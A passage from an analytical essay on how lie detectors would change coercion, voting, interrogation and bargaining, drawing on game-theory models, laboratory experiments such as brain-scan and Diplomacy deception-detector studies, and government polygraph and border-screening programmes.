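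A right to refuse the test would not help much. If pressing a person costs $200 and all 100 people refuse, the coercer still leaves them alone. But people with nothing can safely take the test. If 11 of them do, the remaining 89 people have an average of $202 each, and the coercer profits by pressing all of them. The others with nothing then have good reason to take the test too. This is the same unravelling as before, except that those who refuse face violence instead of a higher price.

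### Votes and hidden files

The secret ballot also protects voters by making their claims about how they voted impossible to check. VotingWorks' *The Secret Ballot* says this gives them "plausible deniability", because they can claim to have voted for anyone and be believed.

Designers of electronic voting systems have tried to preserve this protection. *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* distinguishes three standards. A system has privacy if it does not reveal how anyone voted, and receipt-freeness if it gives voters nothing they could use to prove their vote to someone else. Coercion-resistance, the strictest, means a voter can always vote as she wishes while appearing to obey, even if the coercer deals with her before, during and after the vote. In some designs, she can use a false password while the coercer watches, and the system appears to accept her vote but never counts it.

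A good detector would defeat even these systems, because the coercer could ask the voter whether she had used her real password. A government could test its citizens' loyalty in much the same way.

Evidence from Argentina suggests that parties can influence voters even when they can only guess how people voted. For *Vote Buying in Argentina* (2004), Brusco, Nazareno and Stokes surveyed 1,920 people about gifts from political parties, such as food, clothing and mattresses. Party workers told the researchers that they could judge who had supported the party, partly by whether a neighbour would look them in the eye the day after the election. Brusco and colleagues argue that guesses only somewhat better than chance give voters who want the gifts to continue a reason to vote for the party. They estimate that a gift from the Peronist party raised a typical supporter's chance of voting for its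 presidential candidate from 49% to 66%, though the party may have chosen people who were already more likely to do so.

A detector would add to this pressure. Suppose a party stops giving food to anyone its detector flags as lying when they say they voted for it, and the food is worth $100 to a voter over the next few years. If the detector is 60% accurate, voting for another party and lying about it raises her chance of losing the food from 40% to 60%, an average loss of $20. The average loss rises to $50 with a 75% accurate detector and $98 with a 99% accurate one.

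Coercers may not even need a working detector. Princeton CITP's *Soft Coercion and the Secret Ballot* describes a hypothetical town where people say that a powerful man called Big Johnny can tell how they vote. He makes no threats and may have no way of finding out, but a plausible rumour is enough to influence people. Ascencio and Chang, in *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?*, argue that offering to buy votes works partly because it makes voters doubt that the ballot is secret. Such doubts are common. Stokes's *Perverse Accountability* (2005) reports a 2003 survey of 2,000 Argentines in which 37% thought party workers could find out how a neighbour had voted.

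Deniable encryption lets people hide files in a similar way. One password opens harmless decoy files, and a second opens the real ones, which otherwise look like random data in an unused part of the disk. Under threat, the owner can give up the first password and deny having a second. But someone who really has no second password cannot prove it, and a violent coercer may keep hurting them. A detector would remove both the protection and this drawback, since the coercer could ask whether a second password existed.

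### Interrogation under torture

In Baliga and Ely's model, an interrogator holds a suspect who may or may not know something useful. The interrogator can check whatever the suspect reveals, for instance by sending someone to an address. Each day he decides whether to continue the torture. He has reasons to stop, because he finds torture repugnant, fears prosecution or has other suspects waiting.

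The interrogator would like to threaten silent suspects with prolonged torture. But the longer a suspect stays silent, the more likely he is to know nothing, so the interrogator will eventually give up. An informed suspect may therefore hold out. The interrogator would also like to promise to stop in return for some of the information. But a suspect who starts talking shows that he knows something, and the interrogator then wants the rest. Baliga and Ely quote an al-Qaeda manual warning prisoners that giving a little information will make the torture worse.

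Suppose a bomb will go off in five days. The suspect is equally likely to know nothing or to know five useful facts. For each fact revealed, the interrogator gains 1 and the suspect loses 1. For each day of torture, the suspect loses 1 and the interrogator loses 0.5. If the interrogator could commit to a plan, he would demand all five facts and threaten five days of torture for silence. An informed suspect would talk, but the interrogator would torture an ignorant one for all five days. His expected gain would be 1.25.

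Without a binding plan, the interrogator does best to wait until the last day. An informed suspect will then give up one fact, because that is no worse than a day of torture and the interrogator has no time to demand a second fact. The interrogator expects to gain only 0.25.

Starting a day earlier would be worse for the interrogator. A suspect who talked would then give up two facts, so he would talk only if silence meant two days of torture. But the interrogator will continue into the second day only if he still thinks the suspect is at least one-third likely to be informed. He will think so only if half of all informed suspects stay silent on the first day, and his expected gain then falls to 0.125.

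If the torturer can change his mind every hour, he waits until the last hour and expects to gain about 0.01. Baliga and Ely prove that the value of torture shrinks to zero as he can change his mind more often, however valuable the information is.

### What a detector would change

Baliga and Ely's model allows some inferences about lie detectors, although they do not discuss them. A perfect detector would remove the first problem, because the interrogator would know at once whether the suspect was informed, and silence would not make him doubt it. He would release ignorant suspects and could credibly threaten informed ones until the deadline.

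The interrogator still could not promise to stop while the suspect had more to tell. But with a fixed deadline, this would no longer protect the suspect, because he could not pass for ignorant by refusing to talk. He would give up one fact a day for five days, and the interrogator would never have to torture him. The suspect could also prove when he had nothing left to tell.

The table extends the example to imperfect detectors. It assumes that the detector checks once, at the start, whether the suspect knows anything, and that both men see the result and know how accurate the detector is.

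| Detector | Expected gain, deciding daily | Expected gain, deciding hourly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 75% accurate | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 99% accurate | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| Perfect | 2.50 | 2.50 |

A 99% detector is almost as useful as a perfect one to an interrogator who decides daily, but much less useful to one who decides hourly, because each hour of silence makes it more likely that the detector was wrong. Even if the hourly interrogator starts out 99% sure that the suspect is informed, he does best to wait until the last 11 hours. Very effective interrogation may therefore require either a detector that leaves almost no doubt or an interrogator who cannot easily change his mind.

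Imperfect detectors would also concentrate suffering on fewer ignorant people, who would each suffer longer. Without a detector, every ignorant suspect in the daily example faces one day of torture. With a 75% detector, a quarter of them face three days and the rest face none. With a 99% detector, one in a hundred faces all five days.

In some cases, even a perfect detector might not make the suspect talk. Baliga and Ely find that if there is no deadline, a suspect who is known to have information might reveal anything from nothing to everything, depending on what he and the interrogator expect. If both expect the suspect never to give in, the interrogator has no reason to start coercing him.

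A secret that is useless unless complete, such as the code that disarms a bomb, is also hard to extract. Suppose that giving up the code is worse for the suspect than one more day of torture. He will refuse on the last day, so the interrogator has no reason to torture him then. The suspect can therefore refuse on the day before as well, and the same is true of every earlier day. Asking for one digit at a time does not help, because giving up the last digit means giving up the whole code. The argument holds even if the interrogator is certain that the suspect knows the code, so a detector would not overcome it. But it assumes that the suspect can calmly reason back from the last day and be sure that the interrogator will reason in the same way.

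### Whether torture would "work"

Baliga and Ely's model partly supports Friedman's view that a detector would make torture more effective, at least for information that a prisoner can give up bit by bit before a deadline. A detector might help interrogators even more outside the model, where they often cannot check an answer in time. Friedman adds that the public might find torture less distasteful, because the authorities could argue that an innocent suspect only has to say he is innocent to avoid it.

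That argument would be persuasive because it answers a serious objection to torture. In *Tortured Logic*, Schiemann (2017) examines the idealised case in which torture produces reliable information, spares innocent people and goes no further than necessary. Only two of the eight outcomes in his model give the interrogator everything the detainee knows. Both require the interrogator to be willing to torture innocent people, since otherwise an informed detainee could avoid torture by saying nothing. The interrogator cannot tell whether a detainee is withholding information or has none left, and the detainee does not know whether talking will make the torture stop.

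With a near-perfect detector, an interrogator could tell which detainees had information, so he could threaten them without also having to torture innocent ones. But the detainees still wouldn't know whether talking would end the torture. Someone who expects it to continue whatever he says has little reason to talk, even if the interrogator knows exactly what he is hiding.

Real interrogators may also ignore evidence that a detainee is innocent. The former CIA interrogator Glenn Carle, in a response published with Schiemann's article, recalls being told that a detainee's failure to answer proved he was withholding information. When Carle argued that the man might not know, his superiors took this as a sign that he had "fallen in love" with his detainee. Officials who think like this could easily decide that a detainee who passed the test had learned to fool the machine.

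Torture might also damage the mind that the detector reads. Schiemann cites neurological evidence that it can destroy memories. The doctor Hans Draminsky Petersen, another respondent, doubts that victims bargain rationally. He argues that torture is meant to break them down until they no longer know what they are saying. A detector would classify a false memory as honest if the victim believed it. Tests on hotel reviews and descriptions of friends are also a poor guide to how it would perform on someone in terrible pain.

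The idealised case also assumes that the authorities mostly arrest the right people. Schiemann cites an estimate that the French arrested at least 15 innocent people for every insurgent during the Battle of Algiers. At a ratio of 15 to one, about 83% of the people flagged by a detector with 75% accuracy would be innocent, compared with about 13% at 99% accuracy. Innocent people who were flagged would have no information to give up and no way to persuade an interrogator who trusted the machine.

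### When the victim reads the coercer

A victim with a detector could ask whether the coercer means to carry out the threat. Suppose a coercer demands $900, and the victim would pay up to $3,000 to avoid the harm. If half of such coercers are bluffing and she can't tell which, refusing costs her $1,500 on average, so she pays the $900. With a perfect detector, she pays only those who mean it, so coercers have no reason to bluff and only sincere threats remain.

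Using a lie detector on the coercer can also help sincere coercers. Suppose each coercer demands $900 and only one in five would carry out the threat, so that refusing costs the victim an average of $600. Without a detector, she refuses everyone and sometimes suffers the harm. With a detector, she pays only the sincere coercers. Her average loss per threat falls to $180, but sincere threats that used to fail now succeed, which gives people a reason to make more of them.

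Victims need a much more accurate detector than coercers do, because a coercer who wrongly presses someone with nothing loses $200, while a parent who mistakes a sincere threat for a bluff may lose a child. If the harm is 100 times as bad as the demand, refusing makes sense only when the chance that the threat is sincere is below 1%. When half of threats are sincere, the victim needs a detector that is more than 99% accurate to be that sure. A mediocre detector that everyone had would therefore mostly help coercers.

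Coercers are also better placed to use a lie detector, because a captive can rarely make his captor answer questions. Refusing to answer might still expose a bluff, since a coercer who meant the threat would usually be glad to prove it.

A suspect who could use the detector on his interrogator might learn that the interrogator would give up after one more day, and decide to hold out. He could also ask whether the torture would stop if he talked. An interrogator who knew that he would want more information could not honestly say yes. The detector would prevent him from falsely promising to stop, but it would not give him a way to commit to stopping.

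The table assumes that the detector is near-perfect and that the person being read has to answer.

| Who reads whom | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer reads victims he would otherwise have left alone | Coercer | Victims with something hidden |
| Coercer reads victims he would otherwise have pressed | Coercer; victims with nothing hidden | Nobody, since victims with something hidden lose it either way |
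| Victim reads a coercer she would otherwise have paid | Victim, if the threat is a bluff | Bluffing coercers |
| Victim reads a coercer she would otherwise have refused | Victim and coercer, if the threat is sincere | Later victims, if more people make sincere threats |
| Each reads the other | Sincere coercers; victims who face a bluff | Bluffing coercers; victims with something hidden who face a sincere threat |

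## Experiments on how people behave when a detector is present

The models of bargaining and coercion assume that people work out their best response to a detector and follow it. Experimenters have tested parts of this assumption in settings where people could win or lose money and could be caught lying. Most of the detectors were weak, but a few changed people's behaviour a great deal.

### A brain scan and a shared bill

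Suppose the residents of a building are deciding whether to hire a security guard. Everyone would benefit, including those who don't pay. If each resident's share of the bill depends on what they say the guard is worth to them, each has a reason to understate that value, and they may not hire a guard who would have been worth the cost. Economists call this the free-rider problem. There is a proof, similar to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem for a single sale, that rules based only on what people report cannot achieve all four goals of making honesty everyone's best policy, approving every worthwhile project, covering the cost and leaving nobody expecting to lose.

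In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) added a brain scan to the rules for deciding whether a group gets a shared good. Ten people each made 50 decisions about an imaginary good while in a scanner. In each round, a screen showed the participant what the good was worth to them, either $0 to $2 or $8 to $10. Participants then reported their value as low or high. The group got the good if the reported values added up to more than its total cost, which was $5 per member.

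A computer program used each participant's brain activity to guess whether the value was low or high. If the guess did not match the participant's report, the participant paid a higher tax. The rules treated a mismatch as a sign of lying, but the scan was not strictly a lie detector, because the program guessed only the value.

The researchers told participants that the program had been right 60% of the time in an earlier experiment, and this time it was right 56% of the time. Participants still reported high values honestly in 99.5% of cases and low values in 96.5%. The groups achieved 93% of the possible surplus, whereas the best rules without a scan would in theory have achieved 23%.

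### Why a weak signal was enough

A simplified version of the rules shows why 60% accuracy can be enough to deter lying. Suppose falsely reporting a low value saves a participant $3 in tax. Participants receive $8 if their report matches the program's guess and pay $12 if it does not. An honest participant matches 60% of the time and breaks even on average. A liar matches only 40% of the time and loses $4 on average, more than the $3 saved.

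A less accurate program requires larger payments to deter lying. If the program's accuracy is p, the gap between the reward and the charge must exceed the saving from lying divided by 2p − 1. To deter a lie that saves $3, the gap must be more than $30 at 55% accuracy, $15 at 60%, $6 at 75% and about $3.06 at 99%. Under the rules that Krajbich and colleagues used, each person did best by telling the truth if the program was right more than 55% of the time.

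Krajbich's doctoral thesis (2011) extends the proof to many other kinds of deal and to any signal that carries some information about people's values. In theory, a buyer and a seller could use a 60% accurate detector to make every worthwhile trade, provided that they agreed to the payments before they started talking. This is much more hopeful than the results for bluffing games, in which people may lie more as detection improves. But the method requires someone who can collect the fines, and a seller who secretly runs a detector on her buyer cannot charge him for failing it.

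The rules can also cost unlucky honest people money. In the simplified example, an honest person pays $12 in 40% of rounds. Participants in the experiment received their average earnings over 50 rounds, so most of this luck cancelled out, but someone selling their only house could not average out bad luck this way. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that people who dislike risk or losses may refuse to take part, and that better detectors would reduce this problem.

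Participants' belief in the scanner may have mattered more than the scanner itself. The program's 56% accuracy was only 1.5 standard errors above chance, so it may have done little better than guessing. Participants got no feedback during the experiment that could have shown them this, and afterwards they estimated its accuracy at 64%. A fake scanner might have made them just as honest, at least for a while. In Holm's story of the captured officer, belief in a detector makes the officer more likely to lie because, unlike the participants, he pays no fine for lying and only wants his captors to guess wrong.

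The experiment differed greatly from a house sale. It had only ten participants and two widely separated values, which the researchers assigned by showing a number on a screen. A program that can detect whether someone has just seen a small or a large number might not be able to detect how much they want a house. The 23% figure also comes from theory rather than a control group, and people without a scanner might have been more honest than the theory predicts.

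### What happens when lying has a price

Experimenters can imitate a perfect detector without new technology because they already know the truth. Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018) did this in *Punishing liars* with a game in which a sender recommends one of three options to a receiver. Only the sender knows what the options pay. One is best for the sender, another is best for the receiver, and the third is poor for both.

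The receiver decides whether to follow the recommendation, and afterwards may learn whether it was honest. In one version, receivers always found out but could not punish lying. In another, they could cut a liar's payment to less than any other payment in the game, at no cost to themselves. Senders were honest much more often when they could be punished as well as found out, which supports Min and Ederer's warning that their results depend on liars having nothing to lose.

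Behnk and colleagues then lowered the chance of detection. Honesty stayed about as high when only half of lies were detected, and in most versions of the game it was still high when 10% were. Oddly, it was lower at 25% than at 10%, which may mean that people exaggerate very small risks. Receivers trusted the recommendations about equally at every level of detection.

To deter lying, punishment had to cost the punisher little or nothing. Behnk and colleagues review several earlier experiments in which punishing a liar also cost the punisher all of their earnings, and the threat of punishment generally did not reduce lying. Bargainers are often in this position. A seller who catches a buyer bluffing can punish him by calling off the sale, but she loses the sale too.

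People can also mislead without lying. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which senders preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could tell part of the truth. A belief detector would not flag a partial truth, so this preference suggests that many people would easily adapt to the detector.

A listener could respond by asking more specific questions, but people may not be good at choosing them. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) gave senders two numbers from 1 to 9. Receivers could see only one of the numbers, and wanted to accept only if the two added up to at least 11. When senders chose which number to show, they usually showed the higher one and exaggerated the other. Receivers were less likely to see the higher number when they made the choice themselves, but they earned about the same either way.

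In the piano example, by contrast, the seller gained by choosing the question herself. The two results do not conflict, because the receivers in Burdea and colleagues' experiment could not set a price, and in theory the most they could earn was the same in both versions. But the experiment suggests that the right to ask the questions is worth less to people who don't know which ones to ask.

### Who listens to the machine

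A detector's verdict affects a negotiation only if somebody acts on it. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus for being convincing. After removing unsuitable answers, they used the remaining 1,536 statements to train and test an algorithm, which was right 66.9% of the time.

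Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that accusing a writer of lying could cost that writer the bonus. The researchers divided the judges equally among four conditions.

| Condition | Accused the writer | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19.2% | 46.5% |
| Could ask for its verdict, but never received it | 23.1% | 48.4% |
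| Could buy its verdict for £0.05 | 31.8% | 50.8% |
| Always saw its verdict | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Without the algorithm, judges accused fewer than one writer in five of lying, although they knew that half the statements were lies. With it, they made about 60% more accusations. But even judges who always saw the algorithm's verdict did worse than if they had simply followed it. They accepted most verdicts that a statement was true, but only 40% of verdicts that it was a lie.

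Only 31% of the judges who could buy the algorithm's verdict did so. It was worth the price, since following the algorithm instead of tossing a coin would have earned them about £0.08 more on average. Those who bought the verdict followed 85% of the algorithm's accusations. They do not seem to have been unusually suspicious to begin with. In the condition where requests went unanswered, judges who asked for the verdict accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% for those who did not ask, a difference that could be due to chance.

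Judges were more likely to ask for the algorithm's verdict if they thought the algorithm was better than the average person, better than they were, or made few false accusations. How guilty they would feel about a false accusation made no clear difference. Their opinion of the algorithm's overall accuracy made no clear difference either, apparently because people who rated it highly also tended to think they could outperform it.

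In the models of communication, listeners make the best use of a detector, but most of these judges did not. People who pay for a detector may be much more willing to trust it, though, and most negotiators who use one will have chosen to. Their trust could hurt honest people, because the algorithm flagged 47% of honest statements as well as 81% of lies. Where lies are rare, most of its accusations would be false.

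The experiment can't show whether a detector makes people lie more or less, because every writer had to produce one true statement and one false one.

### Bargaining over a hidden sum

In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, by Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), pairs of players had ten seconds to divide a whole-dollar sum from $1 to $6. One player knew the sum, while the other knew only that all six amounts were equally likely. They made offers by clicking on a scale, and if they did not agree in time, both got nothing. The 110 participants played 120 rounds each.

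The informed player has a reason to pretend that the sum is small. In theory, deals should therefore fail more often when it really is small, because the risk of losing a deal deters the pretence. The results fit this prediction, with players reaching a deal in 42% of rounds when there was $1 to share and 81% when there was $6.

But the players lost far more money than they had to. Failed deals wasted an average of $1.13 of the $3.50 available, or 32%. Camerer and colleagues describe two equilibria for the game, one that favours efficiency and one in which players always split the money equally. Their predicted deal rates imply losses of about 10% in the first and about 24% in the second. Larsen's used-car negotiations also lost much more than was theoretically necessary, so people's bargaining habits seem to have caused much of the loss in both cases.

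When players agreed on how to divide $6, the informed player kept an average of $3.87. An uninformed player who could read the informed one might have insisted on $3 instead of taking $2.13. In many earlier experiments, players who both knew the sum split it equally. This gives some support to the assumption that two people who can read each other would do the same.

Camerer and colleagues also trained a program to predict which rounds would end in deadlock. It used 34 features of the players' behaviour, such as the gap between their positions and the time since either of them last moved. From about two seconds into a round, it did as well as a program given only the size of the sum, and combining the two kinds of information worked better than using either alone. A mediator could use such a warning without learning anybody's secret. But Camerer and colleagues point out that players who knew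 which signs the program relied on should change their behaviour to avoid costly disagreements, and the signs would then no longer predict deadlock.

Polanski and Sikora (2025), in *What can we learn from applying machine learning to bargaining?*, used data from human bargainers to build one algorithm that imitates them and another that plays the best response to the imitation. Neither algorithm needs to detect lies, so programs like these could exploit a predictable bargainer who never lied.

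### Eyes that know they are being watched

Involuntary signals might be harder to change than offers. In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked the eyes of senders who had a reason to exaggerate. The senders' messages were already more honest than theory predicts. By combining the messages with where the senders had looked, the researchers could identify the true state about twice as often as should be possible under the theory. With this information, receivers could have earned 16% to 21% more. But no receiver had it, so the senders had no reason to hide where they looked.

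In *Strategic Gaze*, Hausfeld, Hesler and Goldlücke (2018) tested what happens when people have a reason to hide their choice. They note that Schelling proposed an experiment of this kind in 1960, with a machine "on the principle of the lie detector" to record what a player was looking at. In their hide-and-seek game, one player picks one of four boxes, and the other wins by picking the same box.

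Seekers who watched recordings of hiders whose gaze no one had seen live won 51% of the time, about twice the 25% expected by chance. When hiders knew that the seeker was watching their gaze live, seekers won only 25% to 29% of the time, no better than without any gaze information. Most of these hiders looked at all four boxes, and a few looked at none.

The same players became easier to read when they wanted to be. In a game where both players won by choosing the same box, the success rate rose from 83% with recorded gaze to more than 90% with live gaze. A signal that people can control may therefore help them cooperate but be useless against an opponent. This is a good reason to distrust any detector tested only on people who were not trying to beat it. Brain activity may be harder to control than gaze, but the participants in the scanner experiment had no reason to try to beat the scan,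 because under the experiment's rules a more accurate scan would have earned them more.

In *Biases in Bluffing*, Holm (2004) had people play his bluffing game face to face, without instruments to detect lies. Standard theory predicts that players will tell the truth half the time, but they told it more often. This fits a version of his model in which speakers tell the truth more often because listeners are better at recognising truths than lies. But other results did not fit the model, and the players may have disliked lying. The experiment therefore gives little support to the prediction that better lie detection leads to more lying.

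### Lies in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European country, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players often promise support and then attack. In twelve games, players labelled each message as truthful or deceptive when they wrote it, and about 5% of the 17,289 messages contained lies. These lies are more natural than lies told on instruction.

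In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true. It uses part of CICERO, a Meta program that plays Diplomacy about as well as people do, to estimate what each set of moves is worth to each player. For each proposal, it calculates how attractive the offer would be if the sender kept their word, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and how much the sender would gain if the recipient went along. A classifier combines these figures with the wording of the message.

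In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, the detector caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one honest message. Its false positive rate was therefore about 0.1%, far lower than that of the general detectors, although with only one error the true rate could be as high as 0.5%. But it missed three-quarters of the lies, most of which contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate. A small chatbot given the same task caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages.

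Chatbots have also done badly at detecting deception in Avalon, another game of hidden loyalties. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) tested five prompts on 480 messages, half of them deceptive, and none classified more than 55% correctly. *PU-Lie* (2025), which describes another detector for Diplomacy, warns that many systems trained on that game learn to label every message honest because lies are so rare.

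The Diplomacy detector relies partly on incentives, so a player cannot defeat it just by learning to sound sincere. A house seller could similarly check whether a buyer who threatens to leave has a better option. But CICERO can calculate the other side's options from the board, and a seller usually has no way to do this. The method did less well on a larger collection of games, where about 73% of its flags were correct. In that test, reviewers judged messages by comparing promises with later moves, so a player who made a sincere promise and then changed their mind would have counted as a liar.

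Wongkamjan and colleagues have not yet tried their detector with people during a live game, so nobody knows whether its warnings would help players win or how liars would adapt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests giving a detector to one of two equally good AI players and seeing whether that player wins more often. The same test would also suit human players.

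### Threats

None of these experiments pairs a highly accurate detector with a real threat. Behnk and colleagues come closest, because their receivers sometimes learned of every lie and could impose a severe penalty. But the penalty was for lying, and no receiver could use it to demand money. The predictions about robbers, kidnappers and torturers are therefore still based only on models.

A small version of the robbery would be easy to run. Some participants would have hidden money, and others could demand it and, if the holder refused, pay to destroy part of the holder's earnings. A computer with a record of who had the money could simulate a detector of any accuracy. With the costs in the earlier example, coercion should become profitable once the detector is right about 54% of the time, and people with nothing hidden should volunteer for the test. Real victims might instead refuse out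 of anger or to support others who refuse, and the models don't account for either motive. But an experimenter could ethically put only small sums at risk, and people who would defy a threat to $20 might still give in to a threat to their children.

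## Detectors in use, and the argument over who controls them

Governments and employers have given people lie tests for decades, and those who fail can lose a job or security clearance, or miss a flight. This history is good evidence of how institutions behave when they own a detector, but not of whether the detectors work.

### Polygraphs and leaks

US intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen applicants and staff. In 2003 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the machine detects liars at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", as MIT Technology Review reports. The report's lead author thought the polygraph too blunt an instrument for national security. Its best-known failure is probably the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union.

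The US government still relies on the polygraph. In September 2026, investigators looking for the source of leaks to journalists tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff (Loving 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*), which has about 1,500 to 2,000 members (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks*). If one of the 50 was the leaker and the polygraph was right 75% of the time, it would flag about 12 innocent people and might still miss the leaker. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA to call the tests more theatre than fact, and worries about how certain they can make their users seem.

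The polygraph tests might discourage leaks anyway. Staff have a reason to avoid journalists whether they believe the machine works or fear it will flag them by mistake. In *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, Schneid (2026) treats the hunt as a sign of how far the Defense Department will go to stop leaks.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets security clearance holders and applicants, is also trying to modernise the polygraph. As of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate people's trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). Critics told Sternstein that such tools lack scientific support, would compound errors and might violate civil liberties in a field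 where people already have few.

When asked about these criticisms, the agency described the project more narrowly. It said on September 30 that its active research did not include generative AI, large language models, coding of facial movements, voice analysis or the detection of micro-expressions, which are facial expressions that last a fraction of a second. It said it would monitor these technologies in case they became useful.

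The slides also included some other models that researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language. The agency did not address these, so it may still be working on a detector that analyzes people's words. Controlled tests of that approach give little reason to expect accuracy much above 75%, and adding it to a polygraph would help only if the two tended to be wrong about different people.

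### Airports, borders and job applicants

In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration launched a programme called SPOT, which trained airport officers to identify possible terrorists by 94 behavioural signs, including micro-expressions. The agency had not shown scientifically that the programme could work before introducing it. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* puts the cost at $900 million between 2007 and 2013, and reports that the programme led to racial profiling.

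The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined SPOT in 2010. Between 2004, when trials began, and 2008, officers sent about 152,000 passengers for extra screening, which led to 1,083 arrests (about 0.7%). Many of the arrests were for immigration offences, outstanding warrants or forged documents, and officials did not know whether any of those arrested was a terrorist. The auditors also found that at least 16 people later accused of involvement in terrorist plots had passed through airports where SPOT operated, at least 23 times in total. In 2013 they recommended that the agency limit further funding for the programme.

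Border agencies have tried to automate this kind of screening. The European Union funded the iBorderCtrl project, which ran trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia that ended in 2019. Travellers answered questions from a computer-generated border guard while software analysed small movements of their faces for signs of lying. In an early test on 32 people, some of whom had been told to lie, the software was right about 75% of the time. A reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered 16 questions honestly, and the system classified four of her answers as false. This is only one person's experience, but a detector with 75% accuracy would be expected to make about that many errors.

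AVATAR is a similar system developed at the University of Arizona. Travellers answer questions at a kiosk while sensors record their eyes, voice and posture. US border officials tried it in Nogales, Arizona, on people applying for faster border crossings. Its developers have reported accuracy of 60% to 80% in experiments, but those figures come mostly from volunteers, who had much less at stake than a smuggler would.

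The Utah company Converus sells employers a lie detector called EyeDetect. A job applicant answers true-or-false questions on a screen while a camera measures their pupils and eye movements. Converus claims more than 85% accuracy, but the scientists who invented the test did much of the supporting research. Employers in Latin America have used it to screen applicants and staff. In the United States, federal law has barred most private employers from polygraphing their workers since 1988.

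### Why use in the field teaches so little

These programmes tested far more people than any laboratory has, but they provide little evidence of accuracy because they rarely established whether people had lied. An applicant who fails a polygraph may be rejected without anyone finding out whether she was lying, and a spy who passes goes back to work. The 16 people in the SPOT audit provide a rare check on the passengers officers let through, but even they may not have been planning anything on the days they flew.

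Confessions can make this problem worse. Suppose investigators question 200 people, half of whom are lying, with a machine that is right 75% of the time. It flags 75 liars and 25 honest people. The investigators press everyone it flags, and 30 of the liars confess. The investigators learn the truth only in those 30 cases, and the machine was right in all of them, so it looks perfect. A machine that flagged 100 people at random would look perfect too. It would flag about 50 liars, and if the same share confessed, the investigators would have about 20 confirmed successes and no confirmed mistakes.

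Confessions are useful to investigators whatever produced them. An agency may therefore be satisfied with a machine that frightens people into talking, and have little reason to pay for a test that could discredit the machine. A writer on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog argues that good tests for deception will come only if somebody forces institutions to care whether the tests work, rather than whether they appear to.

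An outside auditor could test a detector by secretly sending in volunteers, some with something real to hide, such as a banned item in their luggage, and others with nothing to hide. This would not reproduce a real smuggler's fear, but it would give officials a number of known mistakes to explain.

### Who answers the questions

In all these cases, an institution tested an individual who wanted something from it. A traveller cannot test border officers with the same camera, and a clerk on the Joint Staff cannot polygraph the defense secretary. The institutions pay for the machines, choose the questions and decide what happens to people who refuse.

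If a detector were nearly perfect, politicians could no longer refuse a test by calling it unreliable. A candidate who had never taken a bribe could prove it, and voters would wonder whether a rival who refused had taken one. Politicians would then face the same pressure that makes sellers disclose the quality of their cars.

But that pressure to take the test works only if the audience can withdraw its support. Voters can choose another candidate, and investors can sell their shares. People under a dictator may draw the right conclusion from his refusal to take the test but be unable to act on it. A reliable detector might therefore make accountable leaders easier to test, while unaccountable leaders could refuse the test and still use it on everyone else.

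### The case that detectors favour rulers

Keller makes a strong version of this argument in *Don't Build Mindreading*. Keller is writing about Conduit, a company collecting data in the hope of enabling telepathy, but much of the reasoning applies to lie detectors. Keller argues that people who enjoy working together gain little from a machine that finds traitors, a crime boss who fears that his men will testify against him gains more, and a dictator gains the most. Decker says in *No, we should not develop telepathy* that Conduit's technology probably won't work, but would be "the greatest aid of totalitarianism ever invented" if it did.

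Keller's main example is Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews from the Nazis by lying repeatedly to the authorities and spending his fortune on bribes and food. The authorities investigated him and caught some of the people he was bribing. With a good detector, they would only have had to ask him what he was doing. Keller also mentions officials who pretended not to notice the forged papers of people fleeing Yugoslavia, and Polish and Egyptian soldiers who were unwilling to fire on protesters.

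These cases differ in how much a belief detector would matter. Schindler knew that he was deceiving the authorities, and so did the officials who ignored the forgeries, so a detector could have exposed them. A soldier who has never faced a crowd may sincerely believe he would obey an order to shoot, and he would pass every loyalty test until he heard the order and discovered otherwise. To catch him earlier, a regime would need a machine that could detect sympathies he had not admitted to himself. The blogger's classifier that picked up speakers' feelings about their acquaintances suggests that such machines are possible in principle.

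The researcher Carl Shulman, discussing what would happen if AI systems replaced soldiers, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that regimes have historically had to draw their security forces from the wider population and keep them loyal. A detector could have some of the same effect as replacing soldiers, because it would let a ruler identify and remove early those whose loyalty was in doubt.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained why hidden opinions can make revolutions sudden. In his example, ten people live under an unpopular government, and each will protest once enough of the others are protesting. The first will protest alone. The second and third will join if 20% of the population is protesting, the fourth at 30%, the fifth at 40%, and so on up to 80% for the ninth. The tenth will never join. Only one person, or 10%, protests at first, so everyone else stays home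 and the government looks secure.

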